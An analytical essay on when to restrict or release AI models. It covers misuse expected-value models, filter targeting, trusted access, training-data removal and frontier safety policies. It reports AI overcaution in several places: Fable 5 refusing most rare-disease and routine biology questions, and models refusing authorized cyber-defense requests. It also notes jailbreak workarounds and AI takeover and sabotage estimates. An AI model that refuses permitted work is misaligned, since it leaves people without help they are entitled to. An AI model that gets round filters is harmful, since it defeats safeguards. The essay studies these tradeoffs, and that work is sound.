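Suppose each person who learns advanced biology produces a benefit of 1. Each also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic, which would wipe out everyone's benefits and do a further 1,000 of harm. If *n* people learn, the expected value is:

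(0.9999ⁿ × *n*) − (1 − 0.9999ⁿ) × 1,000

For 100 people this is about 89, and for 10,000 it is about 3,050. For 100,000 it is about −995, because somebody will almost certainly cause a pandemic. So it can be sensible to teach biology at universities but a mistake to give everyone the same ability. A university course also takes years and puts students in contact with teachers who might notice something wrong, whereas a person can use a downloaded model alone.

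Scale can also reduce harm. For example, fraudsters can use a new scam to rob people only until everyone else knows how it works.

### When publication helps defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines what determines whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. The same factors apply to releasing models.

Publication helps attackers more if they would not have obtained the knowledge anyway and are able to use it. The attackers who gain most are those skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. How much defenders gain depends on the same two factors, and also on how many more people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

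These factors explain why researchers often publish software flaws after giving the maker time to respond. Programmers can usually write a complete fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet. Defenses are harder to develop in biology, because knowing how a virus works doesn't guarantee a vaccine. There is still none for HIV. Physical locks are also hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and those locks couldn't be fixed over the internet.

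Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably does less for security in AI than in software. They were writing about text generators such as GPT-2, which might produce fake news. A model that finds software flaws is closer to the software case, because defenders can patch the flaws it finds.

They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. In their view, researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

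### Commey's model of delay

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models some of these factors mathematically. Withholding an AI model delays only people who can't get a comparable one elsewhere. A hostile government or a large criminal group might steal the weights, train its own model or use a foreign one. Volunteers who maintain free software may have fewer options.

Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a random time. The group's rate, λ, measures how quickly this tends to happen, and the average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that the group still has no substitute after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*), where *e* is about 2.718. An immediate release makes a difference at that point only if the group would still have been without a substitute. If the model's usefulness to the group is *q*, the capability that release adds is therefore, on average:

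*q* × *e*^(−λ*t*)

In one of Commey's cases, the model is equally useful to adversaries and defenders (*q* = 1). Without a release, adversaries would find a substitute at a rate of 0.2 per year and defenders at a rate of 1.5, so adversaries would wait five years on average and defenders eight months. After one year, release has added *e*^(−0.2), or about 0.82, to the adversaries' capability and *e*^(−1.5), or about 0.22, to the defenders'. The adversaries gain 3.7 times as much because most defenders would have found a substitute by then anyway.

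With rates of 2 for adversaries and 0.5 for defenders, the result reverses, and adversaries gain about 0.14 while defenders gain about 0.61. But if the model is also five times as useful for attack as for defense, adversaries gain 0.68, again slightly more than defenders.

Commey also adds up each group's access over the whole future, giving later years less weight. When a developer restricts the model, adversaries have a higher total than defenders if and only if they find substitutes faster. At Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, the adversaries' advantage equals about two months of immediate access.

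Even then, restriction may be the better policy because of a third group, opportunists, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but won't go to much trouble to find a substitute. A public release gives them nearly the full value of the model.

A developer might instead give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later. Their head start is useful only if they install their protections before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders install protections at rate μ and the head start lasts *T* years, the chance of success is:

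μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − *e*^(−(μ + λ)*T*))

With slow defenders (rate μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (rate λ = 4), a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and making it longer barely helps. With Commey's main illustrative values (μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95), it succeeds about 70% of the time.

### Four release policies

Commey compares this defender-first policy with three others. Controlled access keeps the model on the developer's servers or limits it to approved users. Safeguarded open weights come with protections that experts can remove but that still discourage casual misuse. Minimally restricted open weights have few protections. Commey calculates which policy would be best for society under 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including the speed of each group, the amount of casual misuse and the losses from being unable to recall the weights.

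| Policy | When it tends to do best | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Casual misuse is moderate | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | Casual misuse is higher, but wide defensive use is valuable | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | Casual misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Casual misuse is very low | 6.8% |

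Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument, not to match measurements, so the 43.6% share for safeguarded open weights isn't the probability that they are the right choice. The shares also change with the range of values allowed. Controlled access was best at only 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges, but at 32.3% with wider ranges, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

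Whether controlled access was the best option depended more on casual misuse than on adversaries' speed. It was best in 2.5% of combinations when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. Between the slowest and fastest quarters of the range for adversaries' speed, the share fell from 25.3% to 12.9%. A developer that considers only hostile governments may therefore overlook the people who matter most to its decision, those who would misuse the model casually.

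There is some evidence about how quickly substitutes appear. Commey cites AISI's July 2026 finding that the leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. But people who can download a model may not be able to use it. The developer of Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, recommends running it on at least 64 specialized chips, which few small hospitals own.

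Restrictions have also delayed defenders in practice. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in of July 2026, its staff first asked hosted models to analyze the attacker's commands. The models refused because the material looked like an attack. The staff then did the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. One incident can't show how often this happens. Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models.

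The main weakness of Commey's model for this question is that someone must say in advance how bad a catastrophe would be. It also assumes that groups find substitutes independently, but a leak could give everyone the AI model on the same day.

### Accepting some deaths to reduce a larger risk

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* that an open release could kill many people and still do more good than harm. He wrote it in 2025, after Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic training make biological or similar weapons. Models from several other companies had already outscored expert virologists on a test of virology skills.

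Greenblatt estimates that open-weight models with this ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if such models existed only behind good safeguards. Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. The models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year." An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would add only 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the 100,000 figure requires a bigger increase or the possibility of something worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many competent terrorists would try.

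At $1 million to $10 million per life, the harm is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. The case for release depends instead on the danger that future AI systems will escape human control. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects AI takeover and other risks to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Open weights might reduce these risks by letting outside researchers study and retrain capable models and making the public more aware of what AI can do.

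The expected toll is 20 percent of 8 billion people, or 1.6 billion deaths. If a year of open release reduced that toll by just 1 part in 16,000, it would save 100,000 lives and offset the deaths from misuse. An increase of the same size would double the total harm. Nobody can measure such a small effect, so the conclusion depends mostly on judgment about whether open weights help or hurt.

Several commenters on the post thought open weights might hurt. One argued that pandemics make societies worse at decisions, and that open weights would give countries such as North Korea a starting point for dangerous models they couldn't build themselves. Another said that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models, preferring smaller ones, which are less dangerous to release. Greenblatt agreed that the benefits were uncertain, but expected researchers to use larger models over time.

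Greenblatt doesn't recommend releasing such models, describing it as "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in risk. Greenblatt advises only that people worried about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against their release. Greenblatt thinks a company that released one without approval from an impartial and legitimate body would be acting aggressively. The people who died in a pandemic would not have agreed to this tradeoff, even if it saved more lives overall.

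Greenblatt also thinks open release would probably become bad once models could speed up AI research by about half or could survive and copy themselves without human help. The case for it would be weaker if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. These conditions can change, so an answer that was reasonable in 2025 may be wrong for a newer model.

### Facts that would tip the balance

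If a developer has good reason to think its model can help people with little training make dangerous viruses, three facts favor restricting it. Most of these people have no other source of such help, one success could kill millions of strangers, and a vaccine may take too long or never arrive. The case for restriction would be weaker if amateurs could already get the same help elsewhere, or if suppliers reliably refused to sell them the materials.

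Withholding a model that finds flaws in common software mainly delays defenders if governments and criminal gangs already have something similar and small hospitals and volunteer programmers do not. That favors release, provided defenders can install fixes quickly and casual attackers can't do much damage first. If most hospitals take a year to update their software, a public release could leave them worse off.

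Developers rarely know these facts. Commey lists several that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm comes from people who would attack only if a model were easy to get. A developer could start by recording how long its approved partners take to install the fixes its model finds.

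## Restrictions narrower than withholding

If a model's potential harms and benefits are equal, a developer that can only release it or withhold it has no reason to prefer either. But suppose unrestricted use of the model would do 100 units of good and 100 of harm, and a filter could stop 80% of the harmful use while blocking only 10% of the legitimate use. Releasing the model with the filter would then do 90 units of good and 20 of harm, a net benefit of 70, compared with 0 for either full release or full withholding.

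### How well a restriction targets misuse

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this balance the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as the product of two ratios:

(harm from misuse ÷ benefit from use) × (share of harm prevented ÷ share of benefit lost)

A restriction does more good than harm if the result is above 1. In the example, the result is 1 × 8, or 8. Withholding the model prevents all of the harm and loses all of the benefit, so its second ratio is 1, and it is worthwhile only if the harms are larger than the benefits. Even a well-targeted filter can fall below 1. If misuse would do only 5 units of harm, the same filter scores 0.4, and the developer should leave it out.

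Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to deal with misuse later, as police do with fraud, because by then people know more about what the user did. They think restricting a capability makes most sense when later measures work badly, the harm is large, and the restriction spares legitimate uses. Their clearest case is chemical weapons. In 2021, two researchers changed a drug-discovery program so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within hours, the program had listed over 40,000 toxic molecules on an ordinary laptop. Scam emails are a harder case because they can look just like honest marketing.

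Filters can block legitimate requests (false positives) and allow harmful ones (false negatives). In 2023, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden in a funny hat, a false positive. But users could get around filters on violent images by asking for a horse lying in "a puddle of red liquid."

Suppose people send a model a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter blocks 1% of the legitimate requests (its false positive rate) and allows 5% of the harmful ones (its false negative rate).

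| | Harmful requests | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 9,999 |
| Allowed | 5 | 989,901 |

The filter classifies nearly every request correctly, yet more than 99% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. Catching the last five harmful requests would barely change that percentage. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would help much more, since the filter would then block only about 1,000 legitimate requests.

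The original filter blocks about 105 legitimate requests for each harmful one, so it is still worth having if answering a harmful request does, on average, over 105 times as much damage as blocking a legitimate one. That is easy to believe of requests for help with a biological weapon, but not of requests for crude poems.

### Filters on a hosted model

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 is for the public and has filters for areas including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 is only for trusted partners and has some of those filters removed. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the same way in September.

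The cybersecurity filter works in two stages. A small program called a probe checks the model's internal activity in every conversation. If it finds something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. When a conversation is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. A false positive therefore does less harm, because the user still gets an answer, though possibly a worse one.

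The filters worked well against undisguised attacks. They flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Without the filters, the model gained full control of the program on more than half of the flaws. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the filters on any request. They found none in over 1,000 hours, though AISI made progress toward one in a brief test.

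Anthropic chose broad filters so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and acknowledged that they would catch harmless requests. It said the filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that most requests about biology and chemistry would go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also requires 30 days of data retention for all use of these models, which helps it detect new attacks. That may be a problem for a hospital or law firm that has promised not to let anyone else store its records.

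### Wrongly blocked work in biology and security

A restriction with a low average refusal rate can still block much of what a few users need. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports how Fable 5 handled questions from eight medical and biological tests. The model refused 17.4% of the questions on MedQA, which resembles the American medical licensing exam, and 99.4% on RareBench, which asks for diagnoses of rare diseases. GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused almost none on either.

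Most of the refused questions on MedQA were not especially hard. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, mostly because it refused them, and all three other models answered 215 of those correctly. When Fable 5 did answer, it did at least as well as the others on every test. Its refusals were also inconsistent. It answered two of RareBench's three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder, and refused the third.

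Okonkwo and colleagues were puzzled that Opus 4.8 never answered the blocked requests. They were using Anthropic's API, where, according to the system card, a blocked request fails unless the customer has set up a replacement. A doctor using the app would have got an answer from Opus 4.8, which ranked the correct disease first in 27.4% of RareBench cases. The test therefore overstates the loss to app users, but not to a laboratory whose software relies on the API's default settings.

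Other companies' filters have similar problems. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) includes 61 routine research tasks based on published work and 46 tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers do when developing antivenom. One hazardous task asked for help producing a protein that was described only in an attached file and was actually a toxin. Nearly all of the 16 combinations of models and agent software tested refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones.

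By Anderljung and Hazell's measure, filters like these have a targetedness ratio below 1, meaning they block a larger share of good uses than of bad ones. However, the routine tasks were full of alarming words and the researchers wrote the hazardous ones to avoid them, so the results probably understate how well the filters work in ordinary use. Most refusals came from the companies' filters before the model had examined the data. When the researchers asked models to judge whether a task was dangerous, some recognized hazards they had otherwise missed, but the filters blocked so many requests that few such cases were left to study.

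Over-blocking also affects people who defend computer systems. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorized cyber defense competition, in which every request was legitimate. Models refused 12.2% of requests overall. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload," compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without such words. Telling the model that the work was authorized did not remove the difference.

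*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging each request by its technical content instead of its topic or the user's stated intentions. A developer would consider how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much damage the attack could do, how technically complex the request is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. A model might then explain a well-known flaw but would refuse to produce a finished attack on a power station.

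Some evidence suggests that better targeting is possible. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models and found that a model can refuse more high-risk biology requests without refusing more of biology in general. Most models answered the large majority of harmless questions. But *RefusalBench* (2026) warns that companies have no shared body of evidence to support claims that their new models wrongly refuse fewer scientific requests.

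### Trusted access

Trusted access checks the user instead of the request, since a program's owner and a thief may ask for the same thing.

Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to its partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that protect critical software. These partners already had access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic also planned a program that would give a small number of biologists Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry filters. The cybersecurity filter would stay in place, so a dishonest biologist would gain no extra help with hacking.

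One of Anthropic's tests shows the kind of help other biologists might be missing. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI expert, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the teams included a specialist in plant disease. With help from Mythos 5, two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed all three with one. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. According to the system card, the test was also the strongest single piece of evidence that the model could replace the rare experts needed to create new biological weapons.

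How much the public loses under trusted access depends on how widely the benefits are spread. Suppose 5,000 laboratories could use a model well and the developer admits 200. The public loses little if those 200 would produce most of the discoveries, but it loses 96% of the benefit if all 5,000 would contribute equally. Vetting can also fail to prevent misuse, because an approved user may turn dishonest or have their password stolen.

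Decisions about who gets access have already caused disputes, as when the government approved the customers for GPT-5.6 Sol. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used nationality, a crude test that excludes a careful foreign hospital but not an American criminal. A large company can probably prove its good intentions more easily than a volunteer who maintains free software, though the volunteer's code may be just as important.

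Wintermute and colleagues argue that a service for verified scientists should not have to be as strict as an assistant that anyone can use. Trusted access can therefore reduce the harm from broad public filters, but only for people who can obtain it.

### Removing dangerous material from training

Server filters and vetting cannot protect a model whose weights anyone can download. Its developer can instead try to make the model worse at dangerous tasks before release, for example by leaving certain material out of its training. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026.

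Moonshot noticed that its models became better at finding and exploiting software flaws with further training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this partly to security material in its general training data and partly to security tasks in a later stage of training, where the model practices and receives rewards. Moonshot removed both but kept general coding.

It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these results:

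| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the previous model) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material included | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material removed | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open model) | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and an 81% success rate will not hinder an attacker much if they can try many targets. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the removal probably left whatever K3 had already learned.

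Removing material from a model's training data works better when a harmful ability depends on particular material that legitimate users don't need. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of removing sexual images from an image generator's training data, which makes it worse at producing fake sexual images of real people. Hacking is harder to remove this way because someone who understands code well can often see how to break it, and defenders also lose any skill the model loses. People who have the weights can also train the model on the missing material.

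Moonshot's modest aim, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, was to avoid extending the "absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. The company also argued that open models help more organizations check their own software, including neglected older systems. Moonshot's case is partly an argument about marginal risk, and it is weaker for attackers who can't get access to the better closed models. AISI, quoted by The Decoder, warns that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

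### How much evidence a narrow restriction needs

A restriction that costs little can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose a model would bring benefits of 100 and has some chance of being dangerous, in which case it would do 1,000 of harm. A filter would prevent 80% of that harm and lose 5% of the benefits. The expected values are:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release freely | Release with filter | Withhold |
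|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | 94.8 | 0 |
| 5% | 50 | 85 | 0 |
| 60% | −500 | −25 | 0 |

The filter is better than free release once the chance of danger exceeds about 0.6%. With the filter available, the developer should withhold the model only if that chance exceeds 47.5%, compared with 10% if it had no filter. A good narrow restriction therefore needs much weaker evidence than withholding does, and it makes withholding harder to justify.

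This depends on good targeting. If the filter prevented half the harm but also lost half the benefits, it would not be better than both other choices at any level of danger. A filter that blocked more legitimate than hazardous research would do even worse. A developer needs good evidence that its filter works, even if it needs little evidence that its model is dangerous.

Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 in this way on weaker evidence. It judged that the model fell short of its capability threshold for creating new biological and chemical weapons, though less clearly than earlier models had, and put it in the lower of its two risk categories for hacking. It still blocked work in both areas in the public version. Some restriction was reasonable, given how close Anthropic thought the model was to the biological threshold. It is more doubtful whether the restriction needed to cover most of biology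 and chemistry, especially for researchers who could not join the trusted access program.

Weak evidence can also justify too many restrictions if nobody adds up their downsides. Ten filters that each block a different 5% of legitimate uses would together block half of them.

### Dangers that nobody has specified

Someone who builds a filter has to decide what it should look for. Anthropic trained its cybersecurity filter on examples of harmful conversations, so it will probably work best against attacks that resemble those examples. Moonshot could remove security material because it had already noticed its models' hacking ability and had a way to measure it. But Anderljung and Hazell point out that the possible misuses of large general-purpose models are hard to foresee.

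A developer can try to cover unknown dangers by blocking a whole subject. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons, but widened the filter because it was no longer certain that this was enough. One reason was that Mythos 5 could predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It did this better than specialized models, although Anthropic had not deliberately trained it to. The same ability might help somebody design a dangerous virus.

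Blocking a model from answering most biology questions guards against dangers the developer has not foreseen, but it also keeps the public from discovering unforeseen benefits. The symmetry objection therefore still applies within biology, even though people can use the model for everything else. To answer it, the developer needs some reason to think that the unknown dangers in biology are larger or more likely than the unknown benefits.

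With trusted access, the developer only has to decide whom to trust, so it doesn't need a list of dangers. Approved users can explore what the model can do and report what they find. But a small group of biologists at established institutions will probably miss some of the uses that farmers, patients or amateur naturalists would think of.

With hosted access, the developer can also adjust its filters when an unforeseen danger appears, and Anthropic's 30 days of records may help it notice one. If someone who has downloaded K3.1 Pro finds a danger next year that nobody thought to test for, Moonshot can only try to keep that danger out of its next model.

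## How company policies and laws treat capabilities not yet shown

Suppose a model has passed an easy rule-out test, and its developer estimates a 38% chance that it has a dangerous ability. A company that adds safeguards unless it can show a model is safe would restrict this one, while a company that adds them only after testers have shown a model is dangerous would not. The two companies could agree about the evidence and still make opposite decisions, because they put the burden of proof on different sides.

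Many developers have written policies that settle this kind of question in advance. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organization GovAI.

### Six policies and five questions

The table includes two versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* because the policy has changed so much. Version 2.2 (2025) applied until February 2026, and version 3.4 (2026) took effect in July. The table also covers OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025), and the safety and security chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025).

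| Policy | What triggers stronger safeguards? | Who has to show what? | What safety margin? | Are benefits weighed? | Do rivals' models count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A capability the company can't rule out | The company must show that the model is far enough below the threshold | Room for later improvements, with no fixed number | When setting the rules, not for each release | They could justify weaker safeguards |
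| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A threshold the company judges relevant | The company explains its reasoning; a "strong argument" is mostly a recommendation | No fixed margin | Yes, in regular reports | Yes, with board approval if they matter a lot |
| OpenAI | A High or Critical capability and, in practice, one not ruled out | The company judges the model and its safeguards | A cautious estimate if a model may be hiding its ability | Not in the thresholds | They can justify weaker safeguards, under conditions |
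| Google DeepMind | A warning score set below the critical level | The company must make a safety case before release | The gap between the two levels | Only in general terms | Some safeguards depend on wide adoption |
| Meta | Significant help toward a specified catastrophe | Testers must find that the model gives such help | None stated | Yes | Yes, as part of what people can already do |
| EU Code | A risk that is unacceptable once a margin is added | The company must justify its judgment | Required, with no fixed number | No separate step | A similar model already found safe can reduce testing |

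### Showing that a model is far enough from danger

Version 2.2 put the burden of proof on Anthropic. Each capability threshold described an ability, such as being able to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. The company had to test a model fully if it was notably more capable than the last fully tested model, or if six months' worth of improvements in prompting, tools and fine-tuning had accumulated. "Notably more capable" meant an improvement at least as large as four times as much "effective compute" would produce. Effective compute is a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power.

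To keep its ordinary safeguards, Anthropic then had to make a case in four parts. First, it had to work out how people were most likely to cause harm with the model and argue that it had not overlooked a serious possibility. Second, it had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Third, it had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out of a version of the model without safety training. Fourth, it had to forecast informally whether better training or elicitation would change the results before the next round of tests.

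If Anthropic could not make the case that a model was below the threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and adopt stronger safeguards called ASL-3. Anthropic warned in a footnote that it might do this for a long time with models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

This is potentiality reasoning written into company policy, but it is much more specific than "the model might be dangerous." Anthropic named the harm, the evidence that would be enough to trigger a precaution, and the precaution it would take, as Daniel Steel's version of the precautionary principle requires. A critic could therefore dispute whether the tests were good enough, rather than which harms are imaginable.

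Anthropic was less specific about the safety margin, saying it left "headroom" in case someone modified or stole the model in the months after testing. Its 2023 policy had set a sixfold buffer in effective compute, but the company dropped that figure in October 2024 because nobody could confidently predict how large the buffer should be. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges in its log of policy changes that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. An honest rough forecast is better than a precise number with no basis, but outsiders can't easily tell how wide an unstated margin is.

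A burden like this also gets harder to meet as models improve, even if they never become dangerous. Version 2.2 let Anthropic rule out its thresholds for automated AI research more easily, by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Once models could do such tasks, the company had to rely on other evidence. In February 2026 it judged that its latest model was still below the relevant threshold, but said that ruling out the threshold took more subjective judgment than it would like.

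### Strong arguments and risk-benefit determinations

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company promises to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For each threshold, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. For a model that could help amateurs make biological weapons, for example, the argument would have to cover both people who use the developer's products and people who steal the weights.

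Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against that danger and expects to keep meeting its own recommendation there. But it says it can't commit to following all the recommendations if other companies don't. So at the higher thresholds, Anthropic has gone from accepting a burden of proof for itself to wanting every developer to accept it.

The recommendations treat uncertainty sensibly because they require little of a developer whose model is probably harmless. One threshold concerns AI systems that companies rely on heavily and that might carry out sabotage. The developer needs to make a safety argument as soon as such sabotage is plausible, but at first the argument can be simple and rest mainly on what the system can't do. As the danger becomes harder to rule out, the developer also needs things such as monitoring and evidence that the system doesn't tend to deceive people.

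Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The report must include a "risk-benefit determination," in which the company explains whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and another senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision.

Anthropic must follow a stricter procedure if its case relies on marginal risk. This applies when the company concludes that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry, but wants to continue because its rivals would create most of that risk anyway. It must compare its models and safeguards with its rivals', explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and say what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board of directors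 and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

This is a reasonable check on an argument that any company could use to excuse itself. However, the benefits Anthropic may cite include its own ability to do safety research and influence policy. These could benefit the public, but they also give the company a reason to keep going regardless of how much its latest model helps anyone else.

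Some of the promises in version 3.4 depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic clearly leads the field with such a model, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every rival with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

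Neither promise covers a close race in which some companies are careful and others aren't, which may well be the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases like this, but it doesn't say what would persuade it to pause.

### The dropped commitment to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy described it as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. The company removed that language in February 2026.

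Williams and Freund argue that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have caused a scandal, and a pause would have been a credible signal of serious danger. They doubt that people will react as strongly to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and goes ahead anyway. They also point out that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, since it must get outside review only in narrow circumstances.

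But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, partly because a footnote in version 2.2 already let the company weaken its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. They came to view the new policy fairly positively, and would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it won't keep.

Anthropic's main defense is that a pause by one company could leave the most careless developers in the lead. Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of version 3.0, adds that the thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time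 such studies finish.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic adopted ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could not make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks this gap is a reason not to promise a pause. He expects that a company that paused alone in such circumstances would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm.

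Karnofsky also says that the old policy put pressure on the people assessing risk, because Anthropic might have had to stop development for years if they declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models had not crossed those thresholds.

A policy that heavily penalizes a company when a danger is merely possible has a serious problem, because the company itself judges whether it can rule the danger out and has a strong motive to say yes. Removing the penalty should make it easier for the company to report its findings honestly, but those findings would then matter less. Independent testers would address the problem more directly, because they would lose nothing by declaring that a model had crossed a threshold.

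Other critics care more about the broken commitment than about the new policy's merits. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter said that Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding on more than a dozen occasions. Karnofsky replied that the idea had always included escape clauses. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the company credit for announcing the change in advance, but argues that people had relied on its promises and that breaking them will make future cooperation harder.

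Later events partly support both sides. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed its next model by six weeks and might extend the delay (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company held back without a rule that forced it to. But because there was no such rule, outsiders could not have predicted when it would pause and can't tell what would make it do so again.

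### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI begins by deciding which dangers deserve a threshold at all. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company closely tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that passes five tests:

- **Plausible:** someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** testers can measure abilities that closely track the danger.
- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
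- **Net new:** people could not already cause the harm, on the same scale or at the same cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly repair it.

Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself all met the criteria for the first list. Other dangers, such as a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, went onto a second list for further research.

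These tests exclude most of the far-fetched possibilities that make potentiality reasoning look foolish. For example, they exclude a poetry generator causing thousands of deaths, because nobody can describe a plausible way for that to happen. The "net new" test also uses a fixed baseline, as Anthropic did when it compared its models with the online resources of 2023.

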